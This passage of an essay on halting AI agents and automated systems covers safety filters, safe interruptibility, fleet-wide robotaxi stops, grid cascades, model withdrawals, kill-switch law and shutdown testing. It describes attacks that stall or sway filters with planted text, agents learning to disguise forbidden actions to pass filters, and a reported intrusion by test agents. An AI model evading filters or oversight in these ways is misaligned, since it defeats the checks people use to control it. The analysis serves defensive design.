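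The filters had little information for telling attackers from defenders, because an attacker asking for help with stolen commands and a defender asking what those commands did can submit almost the same text. Filters would need information from outside the text to distinguish them. For example, a provider can verify security teams in advance and give their accounts wider permissions, though an attacker could steal one of those accounts. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. Running its own model also let Hugging Face avoid sending the log, which contained some of its stolen passwords, to an outside provider.

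### False blocks as an attack

Outsiders can also use a filter against the people it protects. An agent reads web pages, emails and support tickets that anyone can write, and if the filter reads them too, whoever writes them can influence it. In the *StepGuard* tests, 25.7 per cent of false blocks occurred when the agent had encountered something suspicious and was handling it safely. Someone who wanted to stop a company's agent might therefore only need to send it alarming material.

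Delay can have the same effect as a block. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted text can make a language-model filter take far longer than usual to finish its analysis, up to 148 times as long in one system. The agent cannot act until the filter finishes, and other agents that share the filter have to wait too. Even with a time limit on the filter, an attacker can use the delay to get past it if the harness fails open when time runs out, or to stop the agent if the harness fails closed.

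Choosing by type of action limits the damage, because a stalled filter then holds up bank details but not order enquiries. Keeping outsiders' text away from the filter also helps. Anthropic removes tool outputs from what its Claude Code filter receives, mainly so that planted instructions cannot sway it. This should also make the filter harder to stall, although an attacker may still be able to influence the actions that the agent proposes. The drawback is that the filter cannot check where the agent got a detail such as a job number.

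### Can an agent learn to avoid being stopped?

So far, the agent's response to a block has lasted for one task, but if the agent keeps learning, interruptions can also change its later behaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers still consider carrying boxes more valuable, but the robot has treated their intervention as part of the job. If the person instead took the robot somewhere that earned it more than usual, it could learn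 to provoke interruptions.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be its estimate of the total reward that follows from action *a* in situation *s*. After an action that brings reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, two common methods move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any available action *a*′.
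- Sarsa uses *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that actually came next.

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's chosen action with a forced one, here "shut down". When it rains, Q-learning still bases the value of being outside on the best action available there, which is carrying a box, so the forced shutdown does not lower its estimate for going out. Sarsa's estimate does fall, because it uses the action actually taken next, which is the shutdown.

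A small change repairs Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, the modified method, "Safe Sarsa", updates the estimate with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both eventually behave as though nobody would ever interrupt them again.

The proof requires that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so it can never make an irreversible mistake, and that it keeps trying every action in every situation. The reward must also be correct. The least practical condition is that the stop button must sometimes fail, so that the robot can explore what happens when it isn't interrupted. In one version of the proof, a press works at step *t* with probability 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant no greater than 1. If *c* is 1, the robot ignores about one press in seven after a thousand steps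 and one in 14 after a million, and few people would accept such failure rates in an emergency stop. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows the learning.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several agents that learn together, where interrupting one can also change what the others learn.

The result applies to language-model agents only indirectly. A deployed model usually does not update its weights as it works, so one block does not train it to avoid later ones. Within a single task, it can still read a refusal and plan around it, but the theorem does not cover this kind of reasoning from text.

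Developers often train these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt. This is a concern because the methods usually learn from what actually happened, as Sarsa does. If a blocked run earns no reward, the model may learn to avoid the forbidden action, as intended, or to disguise it so that the filter lets it pass. In an earlier reinforcement-learning experiment, an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained action filter.

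Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data can also bias what the agent learns, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If people mostly interrupt a risky shortcut when it is going wrong, the remaining data will show mostly its successes, and the shortcut will look better than it is. Ignoring interruptions completely during learning, as Q-learning does, also has a drawback, because the robot goes out into the rain every time and someone has to fetch it. If a developer trains on interrupted runs, a fall in the number of blocks therefore doesn't prove that the model has improved. People need to review a sample of the actions that the filter allowed, before and after training, to find out whether the model has stopped attempting harmful actions or has learned to get them past the filter.

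## What happens when many agents are stopped at once?

Stopping one driverless car usually causes a small delay. The car blocks a lane, other drivers go round it, and a recovery crew tows it away. If a hundred cars stop at once, they all need the same crews, and the traffic behind them delays those crews.

Suppose an operator has ten crews, and a crew needs 20 minutes to reach a stranded car and move it. If 100 cars break down on 100 different days, each waits 20 minutes. If they all break down at once, each crew has to move ten cars, one after another. The first ten cars wait 20 minutes and the last ten wait 200, so the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 110.

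This affects when a car should stop. Suppose a needless stop costs 50 euros for a single car and a justified one prevents 50,000 euros of harm. Under the threshold formula for false trips, the car should stop when the chance of danger exceeds 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1 per cent. If the longer wait raises the cost to 275 euros a car, the threshold rises to about 0.55 per cent. A rule tuned on single cars will therefore stop a whole fleet too readily.

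When a hundred cars stop together, the cause is nearly always a shared trigger, such as a failed server, a power cut or a legal order. This is a common-cause failure. Independent faults would almost never coincide on that scale. If each of 800 cars fails on its own about once in 1,000 hours, the operator can expect less than one failure an hour. A car that has lost its connection cannot detect whether its own radio or the whole network has failed. Staff at the control centre could tell immediately, but they may have no way to send that information to the cars.

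### Waymo's queue of questions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune (2025) described driverless cars from Waymo that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking. Some stood in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice before it crosses, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests arrived in "a concentrated spike". Staff fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

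The company gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, but an invented example shows how suddenly such a system can become overloaded. A fleet has 800 cars and 40 helpers. Each helper takes 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help once every 20 minutes. That makes 40 requests a minute, so about half the helpers are idle at any moment.

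During a power cut, a moving car asks once every 5 minutes. With all 800 cars moving, there would be 160 requests a minute, twice as many as the helpers can answer. A queue builds up until enough cars are standing still to bring the requests down to 80 a minute. That happens when

80 × 5 = 400 cars

are moving. The other 400 are stationary, and each request takes about 5 minutes to clear. A fourfold rise in questions has brought half the fleet to a standstill.

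Either doubling the number of helpers or halving the number of questions would remove most of the queue. Waymo chose to reduce the questions and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The drawback is that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. How much protection is lost depends on how often the helpers would have overruled the cars, and outsiders can't judge the change unless Waymo publishes that figure.

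As the outage went on, city officials urged people to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This stop was more careful than the one at the intersections, but it depended on the cars' own driving ability and a working connection.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for what counts as a driverless car's minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes show why one is necessary. He also questions whether a car that has merely paused in traffic to wait for remote help has reached such a condition. Koopman said after the outage that operators should need further permits once their fleets grow beyond a certain size, and that an earthquake would have been a more serious test.

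### A hundred cars in Wuhan

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said 100 or more cars had stopped.

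The police reported no injuries and said that passengers could get out safely. But GDN Online reported that some hesitated to step into heavy traffic, and a column in ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger who was told on screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. That wait is realistic when one car stops, but not when a hundred do. After ten minutes with no sign of staff, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, and got out.

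The police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system. According to the column in ifeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal-risk stop. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily also thought a safety check had probably stopped the cars. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is an official finding, and Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by early September.

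If the cars did stop because they lost the connection, the design resembles the isolation circuit at Fukushima, which responded to a dead detector as if a pipe had broken. Stopping is defensible for one car that can no longer call for help, but when dozens stop on a ring road they become obstacles, and the remote staff who might have moved them can't reach them.

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) cites both Wuhan and San Francisco as evidence that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis vulnerable. If the reported cause is right, this explanation fits Wuhan, and a backup server would have helped there. It fits San Francisco less well, because Waymo's connections worked and a backup server would not have helped. Waymo had too few people to answer requests.

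A draft of a compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, addresses both problems. According to ifeng's summary, a car must handle the situation with its own systems if its connection is unstable or its remote assistance fails. The car's fallback would then not depend on the network, but the car would have to find somewhere safe to go without help.

After the Baidu outage, China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles, which also stopped Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide from expanding, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In Wuhan, the fallback led to many months of interrupted service. Users could book cars again in some outer districts from August. In November, local officials still described the cars as undergoing road tests before a phased commercial return, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported.

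### Protective trips in Spain

The cars in Wuhan got in one another's way, but stopping one did not make another stop. On an electricity grid, one generator disconnecting can make others disconnect. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. Generators that disconnected to protect themselves had made conditions worse for the generators still running.

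High voltage damages equipment, so generators have a trip that disconnects them from the grid when the voltage is too high. Many generators also help keep the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a form of power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When one of these generators trips, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further for the others and more of them trip.

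The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the main disconnections. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds detail from the panel's findings, including which link failed last.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
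| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

A simple model shows why such a cascade can look harmless until it runs away. Let *m* be the average number of further generators that trip because one has tripped. If *m* is less than 1, a single trip leads on average to

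1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

trips in all. With *m* at 0.5, that is two trips, and at 0.9 it is ten. Once *m* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the cascade can continue until hardly anything is left to trip. Testing generators one at a time would not reveal *m*, because it depends on how close all the others are to their limits.

Spanish rules allowed the main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, but required some generators to stay connected only up to 435, which left very little margin between normal operation and disconnection. According to Power Magazine, some plants had set their trips even lower than the rules permitted, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. These settings slightly increased protection for the plants' owners but reduced it for the grid.

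People were too slow to intervene here as well. Grid operators can lower the voltage with devices called shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. In Spain, staff switched these on and off by hand. They had disconnected some shortly before, when the voltage was low, and only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. Staff did not have time to reconnect the rest.

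The grid's last line of defence automatically cuts off some customers so that the remaining generators can keep up with demand. It worked as designed but could not help, because its designers had planned for a shortage of generation and the problem was excess voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The panel found that the protective trips had combined with several weaknesses, including conventional power stations that gave less voltage support than they should have and wind and solar plants that absorbed less reactive power whenever their output fell. Its simulations showed that a larger reserve for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel was reasonably well placed to judge this because experts from two unaffected grid operators led it, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

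Software agents that share work can cascade in a similar way. Suppose ten copies of an agent handle a total of 800 requests a minute, and each copy shuts itself down if it receives more than 100. If one stops, the others get about 89 each. If two stop, the others get exactly 100. A third stop raises the load to about 114, and the remaining seven shut down. The limit protects each copy from overload, but three mistaken shutdowns are enough to end the service. It would be better for an overloaded copy to refuse the extra requests and keep handling its first 100.

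### Everything starts again at once

Restarting can cause a second failure. After the blackout, several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from their own power stations failed, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. Some regions waited up to 16 hours for power. One difficulty was solar generation that nobody could control, which can destabilise a small, newly restarted section of grid by reconnecting too early. The panel recommended clear rules for when it may reconnect. Telephone links to generators and local grid companies had also failed, which slowed the people coordinating the restart.

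For software, the main problem is usually the backlog. If agents normally send 800 requests a minute to a service that can handle 1,000, a two-hour halt leaves 96,000 requests waiting. The service has only 200 a minute to spare once normal work resumes, so clearing the backlog takes

96,000 / 200 = 480 minutes,

or eight hours. If the service normally ran at 950 a minute, the same halt would take 38 hours to clear. Spare capacity that seems wasteful on an ordinary day largely determines how long a mass stop lasts.

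Retries make this worse. If 1,000 agents each retry every ten seconds during an outage, the service faces 6,000 requests a minute when it returns, six times its capacity, and may fail again. Developers can make agents wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so they don't all retry at once. The operator can also release the agents in groups, checking the load before releasing the next group. Some of the waiting work will be out of date by then. An agent that has waited two hours to reorder stock should check the stock level again before ordering.

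### Two models withdrawn from everyone

A legal order can also stop many agents at once. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of its safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic.

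The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, as Perez recounts. According to an Axios headline he cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Nobody had built a way to apply the stop more narrowly, and building one during an emergency would have taken far longer than 90 minutes.

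The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards, but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that nobody had shown any harm, and that other public models were about as capable. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

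How much a withdrawal hurts users depends on whether they have a substitute. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few businesses can have relied on it, and if Anthropic was right about the other models, its users could switch to one of them. The defenders with access to Mythos 5 were a smaller group, but a substitute was harder for them to find because the filters on public models can block the material that defenders need to examine, as Hugging Face found the following month. The number of affected customers is therefore a poor measure of the harm. The episode is also a weak test of what would happen if a government suddenly withdrew a model that hospitals or banks had built into their work over several years.

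Access returned in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a filter to block the demonstrated method. These stages depended on evidence that the danger had gone, whereas Waymo sent its cars back in groups to avoid adding to the traffic. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of conditional return.

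### How much to stop

In November 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published advice on this in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). The paper describes levels at which someone can intervene, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. The owner of each level has the technical control to carry out a stop, and may not be the company that developed the AI.

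Every level also offers narrow and broad options. An operator can block one address on a network or cut the connections between many, and can disconnect one chip in a data centre or the entire building. The broader the action, the more collateral damage it may do. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore advise officials to find out where an incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action, and how to verify that it worked.

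How broad the response should be depends on the incident. Blocking an account or an address may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped a test environment without its developer's knowledge may have copies or connections elsewhere. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that stopping it could justify broader and more disruptive measures.

When it is unclear whether a narrow stop will be enough, the choice depends on what another delay would cost. A company runs 1,000 agents and discovers that customer data are leaking, probably through a group of 20. Stopping those 20 costs 1,000 euros in lost work, and stopping the other 980 costs 49,000. There is a 70 per cent chance that the narrow stop will end the leak. If it does not, the company finds out an hour later and stops the rest, and the extra hour of leaking costs *D* euros. The expected cost of trying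 the narrow stop first is

1,000 + 0.3 × (49,000 + *D*) = 15,700 + 0.3*D*,

compared with 50,000 for stopping everything now. The narrow stop is the better first choice unless the extra hour of leaking would cost more than about 114,000 euros. For a leak of card numbers it might. If the company could check the result after ten minutes instead of an hour, the delay would cost less, and the narrow stop would be the better choice in more cases.

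This calculation assumes the company can pick out the 20 agents. If they share a password with the other 980, revoking it stops all 1,000. Before any shutdown, each agent or group would need its own credentials, and Anthropic would need some way to sort users by nationality.

### Kill-switch law

Several American proposals would require AI kill switches. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and there is also a Senate bill, S. 5417. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to advance the creation of one. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, the proposed switches could quickly interrupt an AI system or restrict the activities that contribute to an incident, and some proposals would let government officials order their use.

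An official with that power could cause a mass halt as well as end one. The June withdrawal suggests asking whether any such law requires the official to find out, before giving the order, what the company can technically stop and who else will lose service. It also suggests asking what evidence the law requires before the system can restart, because without such a standard a precaution meant to last a few days could continue for months.

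Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state", which implies that stopping can be dangerous, but the wording refers to a single system. A supplier might show that its order-handling agent always halts safely, with one order recorded as unfinished and a clerk notified. If a thousand shops use the agent and the supplier's server fails, a thousand clerks may contact the same bank for refunds. Whether the halt is still safe then depends on whether the bank can handle all the requests.

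The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them when they have reason to think there is a serious risk. Perez points out that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or when the system may start again. South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only at the request of a government agency.

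These gaps are typical. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation may resume. No US law written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The leading developers' safety frameworks do not provide for halting a model already in use either.

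### The case that there are too few stops

In about 80 per cent of the incidents that Perez analysed, nothing stopped the system, so harmful stops were a minority. The arguments for caution about mass halts hardly apply to a program that generates fraudulent messages, because turning it off doesn't strand passengers or cut off anyone's electricity.

The harm from a needless stop is also often easier to repair than the harm from failing to stop an agent. The police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and Waymo's cars returned to their depots. Halting an agent after it has stolen medical records does not undo the theft. An official with little information may reasonably prefer to risk a needless stop, provided that nobody depends on the system for anything urgent.

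However, the coding does not settle which problem is larger. Perez asked what stopped each system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether anything could have, but not how much harm a stop would have caused. A shutdown that delayed hospital treatment would enter the database only if someone had reported it as an AI incident. The comparison will also change as people rely on agents for more tasks. Stopping every AI agent would have done little damage in 2023, but it would be much harder to switch off the agents in a city whose ambulances, pharmacies and payments depended on them.

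Perez argues for considering both risks together. He proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at several sites, emergency government powers over computing infrastructure, and regulators' access to the evidence that would justify a stop. He also wants preparations for a stop that fails, comes too late or reaches only part of the system, including backup channels and ways to contain and repair the damage.

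The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good argument for the first part of that programme. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, nobody outside OpenAI could have asked the right company to stop the right agents. Outsiders could only have blocked the agents at the victim's end or used very broad stops, such as cutting network connections.

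## How should an override be specified, tested and reset?

Plant engineers treat a shutdown system as a possible cause of accidents. IEC 61511 requires them to write a safety requirements specification before they build the system, describing what each protective function must do, how quickly it must act, and which side effects to avoid. They later test the finished system against this specification.

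### What a plant writes down first

The standard's volume of guidance shows how precisely a function should be specified with this example: close a named valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a named vessel reaches 100 bar. The example includes a measurement, a limit, an action and a deadline. "Stop the agent if it misbehaves" describes a vague action, with no measurement, limit or deadline.

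Clause 10 of the 2003 edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, lists more than two dozen items to specify. One is the safe state of the process, which engineers define for each function by writing down which flows start or stop, which valves open or close, and in what order. According to the guidance, "shut off the steam" is usually not enough. One heater may be safe if the flow drops below a tenth within a minute, while another needs a valve that seals tightly within seconds. This item is meant to bring out the difference between moving and sealing, since the worn slide valve at Torrance could still move but could no longer seal.

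Engineers also have to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. The standard's example is several vessels venting to one flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. If the flare can handle 100 tonnes an hour and each of three vessels vents 40, any two can vent together safely, but all three would overload it. Reviewing each vessel separately would miss this. The same problem arises when the agents of the thousand shops all halt and ask one bank for refunds.

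The response time determines where the trip point can go. It has to lie outside the normal range but far enough below the danger level to allow for delay and measurement error. Suppose a shop can absorb 5,000 euros of mistaken refunds, and its agent can issue 100 euros of refunds a second. The running total lags by up to 8 seconds and the stop takes 12, so the shop must trip the agent at

5,000 − 100 × (8 + 12) = 3,000 euros.

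If legitimate refunds reach 3,500 euros on a busy day, no trip point will work, and the shop has to slow the agent down or make the stop faster. It is better to find this out by calculation than in operation.

The specification also includes the highest tolerable rate of false trips, which affects how many sensors the designers use and how many must agree to trigger a trip. Once the plant is running, staff must investigate the cause of every false trip. They also compare how often the trip is needed with the rate the designers assumed, because a trip that is needed much more often than expected may have to be more reliable.

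The engineers have to specify how someone will apply and remove a bypass. They also have to specify the reset, which the standard treats as part of the safety function.

### Four ways a stop can be unsafe

A specification covers only the problems that its writers have thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding more of them, and it treats every command in a system, including a command to stop, as a possible source of harm. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

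- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it causes harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long.

One of the handbook's examples resembles a kill switch. An aircraft's crew can switch off the computer that controls automatic braking and keeps the wheels from skidding. It is unsafe to leave the computer on when the brakes are behaving abnormally. It is also unsafe to switch it off before it has finished braking, or when it is working properly and the runway is slippery.

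The fourth type does not apply to the crew's switch, because "power off" is a momentary command. Leaving the computer off for too long counts as giving the "power on" command too late. A halt on an AI agent often has a duration, because some program has to keep refusing the agent's actions. The table applies all four types to the online shop's order-handling agent.

| Type | Unsafe use of the kill switch | Rule that follows |
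|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is charging customers twice, and nobody halts it | The harness halts the agent after a double charge without waiting for a person |
| Given when it causes harm | Someone halts a healthy agent while 60 paid orders await shipment | Staff can block new orders and still finish existing ones |
| Too early, too late or out of order | An operator revokes all access to the bank before the refunds have gone out | The agent's credential ends first and the clean-up credential last |
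| Ended too soon or applied too long | The halt ends while the bank is still processing an old charge, or continues after the warehouse has released the stock | The halt lasts until the bank has confirmed every charge, and a person deals with unfinished orders within the hour |

Each entry describes the actual situation, not the operator's belief about it. "The operator halts the agent when it seems to be malfunctioning" would be a poor entry, because the belief may be wrong. In the next step, the analyst looks for reasons the operator might be mistaken and reasons a correct command might have no effect. The command may never arrive, or the equipment may receive it and not respond. One common flaw is a controller that treats its last command as successful because it gets no feedback. A harness has this flaw if it marks an agent as "stopped" as soon as it sends the stop signal.

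Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but an analyst may still miss situations within them. The method also gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether a stop will do more good than harm.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) adapts the method to AI, partly because a system can become dangerous while every component works as intended. The paper is limited to a simple control loop and does not yet cover several agents acting together, or systems with no single controller, which are the hardest to stop.

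### A kill switch that caused an outage

A kill switch triggered Cloudflare's second large outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its bot-scoring file caused the first. Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the December outage the same day.

Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory while it checks for attacks. To protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, engineers were gradually releasing a change that raised the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers, so they decided to switch it off.

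The staff followed the written procedure and used a kill switch designed to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. It had worked in several earlier incidents. Most firewall rules block, log or skip a request, but the rule behind the testing tool had the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. Nobody had used the kill switch on a rule of that type before.

The switch correctly skipped the rule. Other code then tried to collect the results of the further rules, but those rules had never run, so there were no results and the program failed. The mistake had been in the code for years, but it could have an effect only when someone disabled an "execute" rule.

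The kill switch used a system that sends changes to Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. The change went out at 08:47 and had reached every server by 08:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned to normal at 09:12. For about 25 minutes, websites accounting for about 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles returned an error to almost every request. These sites all used an older version of its traffic software with a standard set of firewall rules. The newer version, written in a language that prevents this kind of mistake, did not fail.

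In STPA terms, somebody gave a command in a situation where it caused harm. An analyst who had listed every type of rule the switch might disable would have included "execute" and could have tested it. That is easy to see afterwards, but someone making the list beforehand might have sorted the rules by customer or urgency instead.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's commentary, defends kill switches but points out that every feature added for reliability brings complexity and new ways to fail. It cautions against reading much into two outages so close together, since random events often cluster.

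### When to stage a stop

The outage equaled losing all of Cloudflare's traffic for about 7 minutes (0.28 × 25). If the engineers had first disabled the tool on one server in a hundred and the repair had taken just as long, the loss would have equaled about 4 seconds of traffic.

Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes through a program that sends each change to a small part of the network, checks for errors and automatically reverses the change if it finds any. For one service, free customers get changes first. According to Cloudflare (2026), the change that caused an outage on 20 February 2026 was itself part of this effort to make changes safer, and was meant to automate a risky manual step.

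A staged stop takes longer, which is a serious drawback when an agent is doing harm. Let *q* be the probability that the stop itself goes wrong, *B* the damage if it goes wrong everywhere at once, *h* the harm per minute while most agents keep running, and *t* the length of the first stage in minutes. If a trial on a few agents would reveal the fault, staging is worthwhile when

*q* × *B* > *h* × *t*.

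Cloudflare's testing tool was harming nobody, so *h* was zero and there was no reason to hurry. Suppose instead that a shop's agents are overcharging customers by 100 euros a minute, and a faulty stop would cost 20,000 euros. Trying the stop on a few agents first takes 5 minutes, which costs 500 euros in overcharges. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the stop will go wrong, staging it saves only 400 euros on average, so the shop should stop all the agents at once. If the chance is 10 per cent, staging saves 2,000 euros on average, and the shop should try a few agents first.

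Besides finding faults, testing therefore lowers *q*, which makes it reasonable to use the stop on everything at once in an emergency.

### Testing the whole chain

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires staff to follow written steps when they test a trip, and to test the entire system from the sensor to the valve. A partial test can leave a fault undetected for years. Let λ be the rate of unnoticed failures, *T* the time between tests, *c* the share of failures that the test can reveal, and *L* the time until someone replaces the equipment. The average chance that the trip will not work when needed is about

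*c* × λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*) × λ*L*/2.

The single sensor in the voting example fails unnoticed once in 50 years. With a complete yearly test, the chance that it has already failed when needed is 1 in 100. If the test misses 30 per cent of failures and the sensor is replaced after ten years, the chance is 0.007 + 0.03 = 0.037, or about 1 in 27. Most of that risk comes from the failures the test misses. Every earlier use of Cloudflare's kill switch was also a partial test, because none involved an "execute" rule.

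Valves wear out, but a software stop more often fails because somebody changes something. The standard requires a full test after any change to a trip's logic, unless a review and a partial test show that the change is correct. For an agent, changes should include a new model, a new tool, a revised harness or a new type of action. A change elsewhere, such as a bank's new login procedure, can also make a stop fail, so regular tests are still necessary.

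How often to test depends on the costs. If each test costs *K*, the shop needs the stop *D* times a year, and a failed stop costs *H*, the yearly cost is

*K*/*T* + *D* × (λ*T*/2) × *H*,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*K* / (λ*DH*)). Suppose a test costs 100 euros, the stop breaks unnoticed once every two years, the shop needs it four times a year, and each failure costs 10,000 euros. The best interval is √(200 / 20,000) = 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The failure rate will be a guess at first, but the square root makes the answer fairly insensitive to it. If the stop breaks four times as often as expected, the best interval only halves.

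A few successful tests are weak evidence that an override is reliable. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 successes in a row, which would mean 25 years of monthly drills. Most tests therefore have to run automatically on a copy of the system, and live drills can then be used to check whether the copy is realistic.

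### Rehearsing a stop on live agents

A shop could rehearse the stop on its order-handling agent as follows.

1. On a copy connected to a simulated bank, courier and mailbox, stop the agent before, during and after every step. Check each time that the clean-up leaves the order either complete or fully reversed.
2. On the live system, have an employee order a coffee machine with their own card. Stop the agent at a random moment while it handles that order. Only this copy of the agent should stop.
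3. Send the command through the same route that staff would use in an emergency.
4. Use the records of the bank, the courier and the mail server to find the agent's last outside effect. The interval between the command and that effect is the real stopping time. The harness's own report is not enough, because Khan found frameworks that reported a cancellation while the action was still under way.
5. Run the clean-up, restart the agent, and check that nobody has left a test setting or bypass in place.
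6. Repeat the drill with something missing, such as the monitor, the usual login service or the person on call.
7. Extend the drill to a group of agents, and measure the load on the bank and on the staff.

Plant engineers run similar checks on a new safety system. They test the reset and the bypasses as well as the trip, feed in impossible sensor readings, and cut and restore the power. Before the hazardous material arrives, they confirm that every bypass is back in its normal position.

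Drills also train the people who may have to use an override. After some exercises with small teams, Cloudflare held a drill on 7 April 2026 in which more than 200 staff practised using its emergency access routes. Only a handful of people had been able to use those routes before.

A live drill carries the risks of both a shutdown and a start-up, so it makes sense to begin with one agent at a quiet hour. If a company considers even this too dangerous, it has reason to doubt that its kill switch is safe to use.

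### Who may press the button

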